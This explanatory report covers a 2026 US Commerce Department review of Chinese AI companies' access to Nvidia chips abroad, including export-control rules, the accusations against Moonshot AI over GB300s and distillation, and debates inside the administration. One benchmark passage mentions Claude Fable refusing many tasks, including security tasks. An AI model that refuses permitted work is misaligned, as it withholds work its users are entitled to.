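# The US review of Chinese AI companies' remote access to Nvidia chips abroad, August 2026

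## US controls on AI chips and the agency that enforces them

In early August 2026, Bloomberg reported that the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on commercial technology, was reviewing how Chinese AI companies access advanced Nvidia chips outside China. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, an account of Bloomberg's report, the review began a few days after a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of obtaining restricted chips illegally. Much of the activity under review, though, broke no clear rule. US controls kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they could still rent the same chips by the hour in data centers in Thailand or Malaysia.

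### The agency and its vocabulary

BIS uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to control dual-use items, which are commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), BIS chairs an interagency process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The EAR's list of controlled items includes the most powerful AI chips, under entry 3A090, and computers that contain them, such as servers, under entry 4A090.

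Moving a listed item may require a license, which is BIS's permission for a transaction, depending on where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. A license can be required for an export, such as sending a chip from the United States to Thailand; a reexport, such as sending it on from Thailand to China; or an in-country transfer, such as handing it to a new user inside Thailand. TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, even if they never enter the United States.

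How much a license requirement restricts exports depends on how officials review applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant persuades them otherwise, which in practice comes close to a ban. Case-by-case review carries no presumption either way. Licenses can also carry conditions, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, has advised BIS to consult the other departments before changing or removing those conditions.

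Some controls depend on the buyer's identity. The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy, and anyone who wants to send them controlled items needs a license, which BIS usually refuses. Other controls depend on the buyer's nationality. Several of the chip rules apply to any company with its headquarters in a Country Group D:5 country, meaning one on the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. They also apply to any company whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in such a country, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

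BIS splits its work between two branches. Export Administration writes the rules and handles license applications. Export Enforcement investigates violations. Its agents trace shipments, visit buyers abroad to check that the goods are where they should be, and build cases that can lead to fines or, through the Justice Department, prison sentences of up to 20 years. These agents cannot create license requirements. Smuggling already violates an existing requirement, but with rented chips the agents were gathering information about a practice that, on the usual reading of the rules at the time, needed no license. Export Administration or Congress would have to change that.

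### The chips and how the rules measure them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Building or running one consists mostly of multiplying the weights by other numbers and adding up the results. Training, the building stage, repeatedly adjusts the weights using large quantities of data. A data-center AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does an enormous number of these multiplications at once, and fast memory mounted beside it keeps it supplied with data.

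According to the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, and leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year. A handful of smuggled chips therefore does little for a company that wants to train a frontier model. It needs thousands of chips in one place, with power, cooling and fast connections between them, all of which a large rented data center already has.

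The GB300, the Nvidia product in the Moonshot accusation, is built around the Blackwell Ultra GPU, a Blackwell-generation chip with 288 gigabytes of memory. Two of these GPUs and one Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor that manages their work, form the unit that gives the product its name. AMAX's *LiquidMax® RackScale 72* (2025), a server maker's specification, describes a rack of 18 servers ("compute trays"), each with four GPUs and two CPUs. Nvidia sells this combination of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as the GB300 NVL72, a single liquid-cooled cabinet with links fast enough for its chips to work together almost as one machine. People use "GB300" loosely for the GPU, the unit, the server or the rack, so a statement that a company has "GB300s" can refer to very different amounts of hardware.

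To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS relies mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. The technical notes to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) define it like this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each of these as two operations, so "2 × MacTOPS" is normally the speed on the datasheet. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because its maker quotes its speed on short numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP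 counts.

Take the H100, the Nvidia chip that many AI companies used for training before Blackwell. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk. The asterisk matters. An earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024) has the explanation in a footnote: the starred figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, and the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without it. So:

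3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same result because the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). This is more than three times the 2023 rule's control threshold of 4,800.

The GB300's TPP can be calculated the same way, but the result depends on the bit length. Nvidia rates a full rack at 1,080 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers without sparsity. Divided among its 72 chips, that is 15,000 trillion per chip, which multiplied by 4 gives 60,000 TPP. On 8-bit numbers the rack performs about 360 quadrillion operations per second, a figure that also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*, and the same calculation gives 40,000 TPP. The higher value is the legal one, but the lower is probably a better guide for training,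 which developers have mostly done with 8-bit or longer numbers. By that measure, a GB300 chip is worth about two and a half H100s.

Some rules use aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a shipment or a building. One GB300 rack has an aggregate TPP of about 4.3 million.

### Controls on sales, 2022 to 2026

The current controls began in late August 2022, when the US government sent letters telling Nvidia and its competitor AMD that certain chips now needed a license for export to China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On October 7 BIS issued a general rule covering advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Its stated aim was to keep China's military and intelligence services from developing advanced weapons and AI surveillance. It was an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. BIS later defended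 the haste by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts for supercomputers.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon slowed down the connections, left the arithmetic almost untouched, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with two performance tests, the National Law Review reported. The new rule covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if the chip packed that performance into a small enough area of silicon. The second test kept buyers from assembling many small chips into the equivalent of a big one.

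In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries, among them Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country, wherever they took delivery. It set a presumption of denial for China and for Chinese-owned buyers abroad, and a presumption of approval for most other buyers in the newly covered countries. The requirement did not extend to Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, so a data center company there could buy the chips without a license, provided it was not Chinese-owned and the seller did not know that the chips would end up with someone barred from having them.

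In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried to replace this patchwork with a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a license to send advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes three groups of countries: close partners with practically no restrictions, countries under arms embargo with nearly complete restrictions, and everybody else. In the last group, which included Thailand and Malaysia, a buyer without ties to an embargoed country could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without an individual license. The White House put this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which matches the H100 calculation above (26.9 million ÷ 15,832 is about 1,699). The same limit would allow about six racks of GB300s.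 Larger buyers could apply for a special status with higher limits and security conditions.

Companies were to comply with the Diffusion Rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, after protests from the chip industry and foreign governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a new one. But BIS did not formally repeal most of the old rule until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the meantime, the firm writes, it was unclear which parts remained valid where the rule had restated earlier BIS guidance.

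One uncertainty was whether a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, in Malaysia for example, still needed a license when BIS was not enforcing the rule that most recently set out the license requirements. On May 31, 2026, BIS posted guidance saying that it did, and a spokesperson told reporters that the requirement had been "in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Moves to Close AI Chip Loophole for China Firms Abroad* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, presents the same guidance as a move to close a potential loophole. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. In BIS's view the 2023 requirement had never lapsed, but for a year BIS had given exporters an excuse to be unsure about it, and some may have shipped chips on that basis.

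While BIS kept its restrictions on subsidiaries, the White House loosened those on China itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as the H100 but more and faster memory. BIS carried out the decision on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

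That rule moves applications to ship certain chips from the United States to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read from and write to its attached memory, and it often limits how fast a finished model runs for users. The exporter must also show that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the United States.

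The Chinese buyer must also check who its customers are and keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network. The application must list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company is. So by January 2026 BIS was already asking about remote access, but only for chips it was licensing for export to China.

The rule did not change the treatment of Chinese companies outside China. As a result, an application to ship H200s from the United States to a company in Shanghai could get case-by-case review, while one to ship the same chips to that company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur still faced a presumption of denial.

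The GB300 exceeded both limits in the January rule, with a TPP of 60,000 against 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second against 6,500. The same presumption of denial covered every other chip that reached either limit. Trump had said in 2025 that sales of advanced Blackwell chips to China were off the table, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House*, a Next Web article on the Moonshot accusation, that the ban on Blackwell sales to Chinese companies still stood in July 2026. In Thailand, BIS required a license for GB300 racks if the data center ordering them was Chinese-owned, but not if it was Thai-owned.

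## The accusation against Moonshot AI

### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company, founded in 2023, that develops the Kimi large language models. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, lists Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among its investors and reports that it raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion. According to InfoQ (2025), Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on H800s, chips Nvidia had adapted for sale in China. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a successor, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones.

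On July 16, 2026, Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on its own servers, and it published the weights by July 27, as it had promised. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an "open-weight" model like this one, and its maker cannot withdraw copies that have been downloaded.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot divided most of them into 896 groups, called experts, and the model uses only 16 experts for each piece of text it processes. About 104 billion parameters are active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Using only some of the experts reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because all of them must be ready for use. At four bits per parameter, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more linked chips.

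The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model trails two American ones overall, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was close, though, and on most tests it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been among the best models only weeks before. These are some of the scores on the model card:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
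| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1354 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

Elo scores come from pairwise comparisons. On the usual scale, the 61-point gap on GDPval-AA means graders would prefer Fable's work to K3's about 59 times in 100.

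Moonshot ran many of the other tests itself, and some of those comparisons are skewed in K3's favor because the weaker Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable refused a request. This happened in 35% of the tasks on SWE-Marathon, a long programming test where K3 scored 42 and Fable scored 35. The two Elo scores come from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, whose testing largely confirmed Moonshot's results, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. The firm also found that K3 made things up more often than its predecessor.

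K3's most noticed result came from Arena, a site where people compare the work of two models without knowing which is which. K3 ranked first at building web pages and other user interfaces, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that K3 tied with Sol in Arena's general text ranking.

Gordon writes that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of Fable's class until early 2027. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote "This is concerning" on X the next day and blamed American over-regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Others in Washington instead wanted to know which chips Moonshot had used, since export controls were supposed to keep Chinese companies from building such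 models.

K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the program, while the best American models did so with 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI published these results on July 23, the day after the White House accusation.

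### The post of July 22

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on X that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s, used GB300s in Thailand, and distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another.

Kratsios published no evidence, as The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* noted. The passages that news outlets quoted do not give the number of chips, a seller, a date or a data center. In February, a senior official had made a similar accusation against another Chinese company, DeepSeek, saying it trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, according to Chiacu, who covered the Kratsios post for Reuters.

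### The chips

The post makes both chip allegations in one sentence, which says that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". Acquiring servers and accessing chips have very different legal consequences.

As a Beijing company, Moonshot needed a US license to receive GB300s anywhere. If Moonshot or a subsidiary took delivery of such servers, the supplier almost certainly broke the export rules, and so did Moonshot if it knew, whatever the servers were for. But if Moonshot rented time on GB300s that a Thai company had bought lawfully, neither company needed a license under the usual reading of the rules at the time.

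Kratsios may not have used "acquired" in the strict sense. People also speak of acquiring computing capacity when they sign a long lease, and in that case the whole sentence could describe something legal. He also doesn't say in that sentence where the acquired servers were. He mentions Thailand only in connection with access, although Quartz placed the servers there in its summary of the story.

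Kratsios stated Moonshot's access to the chips as a fact but their purpose as an inference, writing that Moonshot used them "likely to train its AI models". He referred to "its AI models" and did not name K3 in that sentence, although several news reports treated the two as the same. The sentence would still be true if Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand to answer users' questions, run experiments or train some other model.

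The Information soon reported support for part of the accusation. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the publication that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two said the company was looking for more Blackwells to train Kimi K4, a much larger model. These accounts are the best public evidence that Moonshot used chips from the restricted generation, though the sources are anonymous.

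It supports the post less well on the details. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, which relays more of The Information's report, says Moonshot used Blackwells in the data centers of two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough of the chips, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers in different data centers and train across them. This is hard because the chips have to keep exchanging results and sit idle when the connection is slow.

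These were probably not GB300s, because GB300 servers hold four GPUs each and Nvidia sells eight-GPU Blackwell servers as a separate product. The hardware also belonged to other companies, not Moonshot. Someone would still have broken the law, but the most obvious suspects would be the two firms and their suppliers.

Bloomberg reported a much larger source of chips, according to The Next Web. It said Moonshot trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, which several people identified as H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny supplying the 20,000 chips, and it declined to say what they were. It is also unclear where the chips are located, which affected the chances of getting a license for H200s under the January rule.

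The Bloomberg and Information reports can both be right, since developers train a model in several stages and can use different chips for each. How much any racks in Thailand would have added to the Alibaba cluster depends on their number, which the Kratsios post omits. If the cluster's chips were H200s, 20,000 of them would do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 7,900 GB300s, or 110 full racks. Two or three racks in Thailand would have added very little to that, while a hundred would have nearly doubled it.

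The only public evidence about Thailand is a remark from one anonymous source. A person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had a way to access Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them, and the legality depends on which it did.

### The distillation charge

Kratsios was more definite about Fable, writing "we have information" that Moonshot distilled the model while developing K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and that the platform let the company switch quickly between means of access to avoid detection.

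Developers often use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models. A company that wants to distill a competitor's model sends it many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs only accounts, not the competitor's weights. Anthropic's terms of service forbid this, so anyone who does it has to hide their purpose and often their identity.

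Moonshot had faced the charge before. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through hundreds of fake accounts, according to DW. It said the exchanges targeted skills such as reasoning, programming and tool use. In April the State Department told its embassies to warn other governments about such practices and named Moonshot among the companies responsible. Users had also noticed in January that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. This is weak evidence, because the web contains many of Claude's answers and a model can pick up the name there.

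All of this is about earlier models. For Fable and K3, the dates are a problem. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since July 1, about two weeks before K3 came out. He argued that this was not enough time to collect the data, train a model and release it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

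Hancock's argument rules out that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers, but it is less convincing against a smaller role for them. Chiacu writes that the US government had withdrawn Fable over security concerns about a month before K3's launch, which implies that some customers already had access in June. Distillation also need not supply most of a model's training data. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, according to the encyclopedia article *Moonshot AI*. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint had been 5,000 tokens long, they would have totaled 17 billion, about a thousandth of that. Data on this scale is useful in the last stage of training, when developers use a comparatively small number of good examples to teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, and a few weeks could be enough for that.

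Distillation, even if it occurred, may not explain K3's performance. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and their developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting scores for the results. If copying answers were enough, he said, everyone could catch up with K3 by distilling K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the head of Arena, told The Information that K3 was the first real sign that Chinese labs might simply be very good at developing models.

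K3's poor hacking results could have arisen with or without distillation. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible explanation, and Fable does refuse many security tasks, so a company copying its answers would see few good examples of them. But a lab that had trained K3 entirely on its own data and concentrated on programming and office work might well have got the same results.

It is also unclear what law Moonshot would have broken. The clearest violation would be a breach of contract under Anthropic's terms of service. Using fake accounts might fall under computer fraud law, and Anthropic could argue that Moonshot took trade secrets, but it is unsettled how far either area of law applies to answers that a company sells to the public. According to Quartz, bills against unauthorized distillation by Chinese firms were moving through both chambers of Congress in July, which suggests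 that many members thought existing law fell short.

### The replies

Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment from Reuters and other outlets, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models like Kimi as "excellent" and said the US should embrace them. Kratsios had not named a Thai company that could confirm or deny the accusation, and the reports by Reuters, Quartz and SiliconANGLE included no response from Thailand.

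Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked Kratsios on X and called covert distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage". Her reply, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, contained no evidence about K3. Anthropic is probably the company best placed to provide some, since any questions used to distill its models would have gone to its servers. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

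A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that the claims were "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce gave a longer answer the following week, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry said that the US had no evidence and made the same point as Hancock about the short time between the American and Chinese releases. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, that the technique was common in the industry, and that China would take "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harmed its interests.

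The ministry was answering a question about distillation and the threat of sanctions, and it did not mention GB300s or Thailand. This omission is not an admission, but it means the official Chinese denial covered only the distillation allegation, which had the least public evidence, and not the chip allegation, which reporters had partly confirmed.

### Threats of sanctions

The day before the Kratsios post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration would investigate whether Chinese models were distilled from American ones, and that it could impose sanctions if they were. Later in the week he wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms conduct covert distillation on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Axios also reports that the administration had already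 considered putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List because of the risks of open models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models altogether.

Bessent tied his threats to distillation, not chips. This is a little odd, because the unlicensed purchase of GB300 servers would have been a much more conventional reason for an Entity List designation.

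The two measures would also have had different effects, though neither could have withdrawn K3 once its weights were public. Moonshot already needed a license for GB300s, so adding it to the Entity List would mainly have extended that requirement to everything else the EAR covers. Treasury sanctions can stop Americans from doing any business with a company. They were probably the more serious danger for Moonshot in July, when it was trying to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion and planning to list its shares in Hong Kong.

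By early December 2026, no sanctions or Entity List designation against Moonshot had come to light. The BIS review that followed the post looked at Chinese AI companies in general. In late November, BIS put seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, but it did not say that any had done so. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) does not name Moonshot among them. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, Moonshot's investor and chip supplier, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

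## What the review covers and how it began

### Two lists of countries

Bloomberg reported on August 7, 2026 that the enforcement arm of BIS was compiling two lists of countries. According to The Next Web, one covers countries with black markets that move restricted Nvidia chips into China, and the other covers countries where Chinese companies use such chips remotely.

The smuggling list is routine work for export agents. Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), written testimony by the head of BIS for a House hearing on July 14, describes the enforcement unit's main recent cases. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over shipments of chipmaking equipment, Cadence received a $95 million penalty over chip design software, and Bosch settled for $36 million over electronics and software that went to a company on the Entity List. Prosecutors also charged three people with diverting servers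 through Southeast Asia in a scheme worth billions of dollars. In each case, the government alleged that a controlled item had gone somewhere export rules did not allow.

The remote-access list is unusual because it also covers rentals, which on the usual reading of the rules needed no license. Republican Senator Dave McCormick, quoted in Asia Times, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" in such cases. He was promoting a bill to create that authority, so he had a reason to present BIS as having none. The Next Web calls it unclear whether BIS could police cloud contracts.

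Enforcement agents could still use such a list, because some rentals may conceal a violation. For instance, a supposedly Thai data center might have a Chinese parent company and have bought its chips without a license. If officials were considering restricting rentals, they would also need to know where most of the renting took place. Either purpose would explain the work, but the accounts of Bloomberg's report don't mention one.

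Some countries probably belong on both lists. Malay Mail (2025), relaying an earlier Bloomberg report, described a surge in chip shipments to Malaysia while Oracle and others were investing heavily in data centers there. Import statistics can look the same whether a server stays in a Malaysian data center or a smuggler later forwards it to China, so investigators have to establish whether the server is still in Malaysia and, for the remote-access list, who is using it.

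The nearest public equivalent of the smuggling list is *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the non-governmental research group C4ADS. It uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including purchases by universities and shipment by way of Southeast Asia (transshipment). The report sorts the evidence by route, while BIS is reportedly sorting it by country.

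US officials say smugglers are moving the H200, among other chips, according to The Next Web, although President Trump had cleared it for sale to China. Kessler told the July hearing that very few H200s had shipped, even though BIS had approved licenses worth roughly $10 billion, according to Legis1, a service that follows Congress. So a Chinese company that wanted H200s that summer could not count on getting them legally.

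### One inquiry or two

Kratsios made his accusation on Wednesday, July 22. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) appeared in the South China Morning Post at 3:32 p.m. that day Washington time, which was 3:32 a.m. on July 23 in Hong Kong.

Later that week a BIS spokesperson told The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether Chinese firms like Moonshot were accessing advanced American chips. The confirmation came by July 24, when the news agency AFP mentioned it in TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

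The Next Web, following Bloomberg, reports that the review began "a few days" after the accusation. That would put the start around July 25 or slightly later, after BIS confirmed the investigation, though the phrase is too vague to establish which came first.

It is unknown whether the investigation and the review are the same. Both involve the same agency and much the same subject, and they became public within about two weeks of each other. Bloomberg may therefore have learned more about what the spokesperson had already confirmed. But the spokesperson described an inquiry into companies, while Bloomberg described a survey of countries that also covers lawful business. The review could also be one part of a broader investigation.

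The evidence for the investigation is better than the evidence for the review, because it comes from the agency's spokesperson. The review and its two lists are known only through Bloomberg's reporting, and The Next Web does not say who described them to Bloomberg.

The Information did not specify whether the spokesperson meant that BIS was investigating illegal purchases, lawful rentals or both. It reported that Commerce could put Moonshot on the Entity List if BIS concluded that the company had used American chips to train improperly on an American lab's models. That condition combines the chip allegation with the distillation allegation, which the chip rules do not cover. An administration official told The Information that discussions about listing Moonshot were preliminary.

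It is also uncertain whether the accusation caused the review. The Next Web attributes the review to a run of strong Chinese models, with Kimi K3 and the Kratsios post as the latest events. But BIS was already under pressure over Chinese companies' Blackwell chips, and K3 may have made that existing problem urgent. At the hearing on July 14, two days before Moonshot released K3, Republican Representative Bill Huizenga questioned Kessler about BIS's May 31 guidance, which, according to Legis1, appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwells they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes.

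### Disagreements within the administration

Kratsios did not coordinate his post with the Commerce Department, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. This is surprising because BIS, part of that department, would have to investigate the chip allegations, and a public accusation gives suspects time to move hardware or destroy records. The lack of coordination also makes the speed of the confirmation harder to interpret. BIS either was already investigating when Kratsios posted or opened a formal investigation within two days of the post.

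Commerce had by then shelved rules that would have given it more control over chips in Southeast Asia. In July 2025 it had a draft rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand. According to Malay Mail, the rule was meant to stop smuggling through the two countries. The draft exempted some shipments so factories there could keep packaging chips, and it let companies from the US and friendly countries keep shipping without a license for a few months. Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) noted at the time that the draft was not final.

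The draft did not cover security conditions for American chips in overseas data centers, so it would not have banned rentals to Chinese companies. It could still have affected them, because a Thai-owned data center that wanted GB300s would have needed to apply for a license once any grace period ended, and BIS could have asked who would use the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told lawmakers about a stricter idea that would have affected rentals much more directly. Under it, allies could buy AI chips if approved American companies ran both the data center and the cloud service.

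Commerce submitted a broader draft rule to other agencies for formal review in late February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, on March 13, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The rule would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Freifeld writes that the draft considered conditions that varied with the number of chips. For 200,000 chips or more, the buyer's country might have had to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. Foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government. A 20,000-chip cluster, the size Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot, would have fallen into this smaller group.

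After the withdrawal, a US official said the rule was only a draft. A former official thought the reversal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to stay ahead in AI while protecting national security. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits what happened to other proposals.

Several of those proposals targeted Chinese AI companies or their models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports, citing anonymous sources, that Commerce considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List in 2025. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber director's office considered a public warning about the labs. The White House considered an executive order that would have made American companies guarantee the security of any Chinese models they hosted and accept liability for breaches. Commerce also circulated draft supply-chain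 rules aimed at Chinese open models. Officials who wanted to keep regulation from stifling innovation stopped all four.

By July 2026 some of those officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and Axios found that advocates of tougher measures had gained influence. David Sacks, who still advised the White House from outside, kept arguing against such measures. "The Kimi Panic needs to stop," he wrote on X. But he was objecting to restrictions on using Chinese models in the United States, and someone could agree with him and still want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips.

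Relations with Beijing were a separate obstacle. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT. The administration held off to avoid friction with China. At the July hearing, members of both parties complained that nothing had been added to the list for eight months.

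Legis1 connects the freeze to the trade truce that Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached in Busan, South Korea, in the fall of 2025. As part of the truce, the US suspended until November 9, 2026 a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies. As far as Legis1's account shows, the truce did not formally prevent new listings, but critics in Congress thought the administration was putting trade diplomacy ahead of enforcement.

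### What the review could lead to

The findings could lead to cases against particular companies, additions to the Entity List, or a new rule. The review's influence on what BIS did next is hard to judge because, as of early December 2026, neither list of countries was public and no later official statement or testimony about the review was known.

Agents could open cases where they found smuggling, or where a Chinese-owned company abroad had received chips without a license. But Kessler testified that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The unit had 299 positions, and BIS had only 25 enforcement officials overseas. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas, and to raise the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. A survey of countries might at least help BIS decide where to send its overseas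 officials.

The Entity List offered a way to act against a company without proving a violation. According to Bot Mutiny, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides on additions, with Treasury joining where appropriate. But the delay over DeepSeek suggests that more evidence would not necessarily have led to more listings, since a panel had already approved DeepSeek's listing and the administration still held back.

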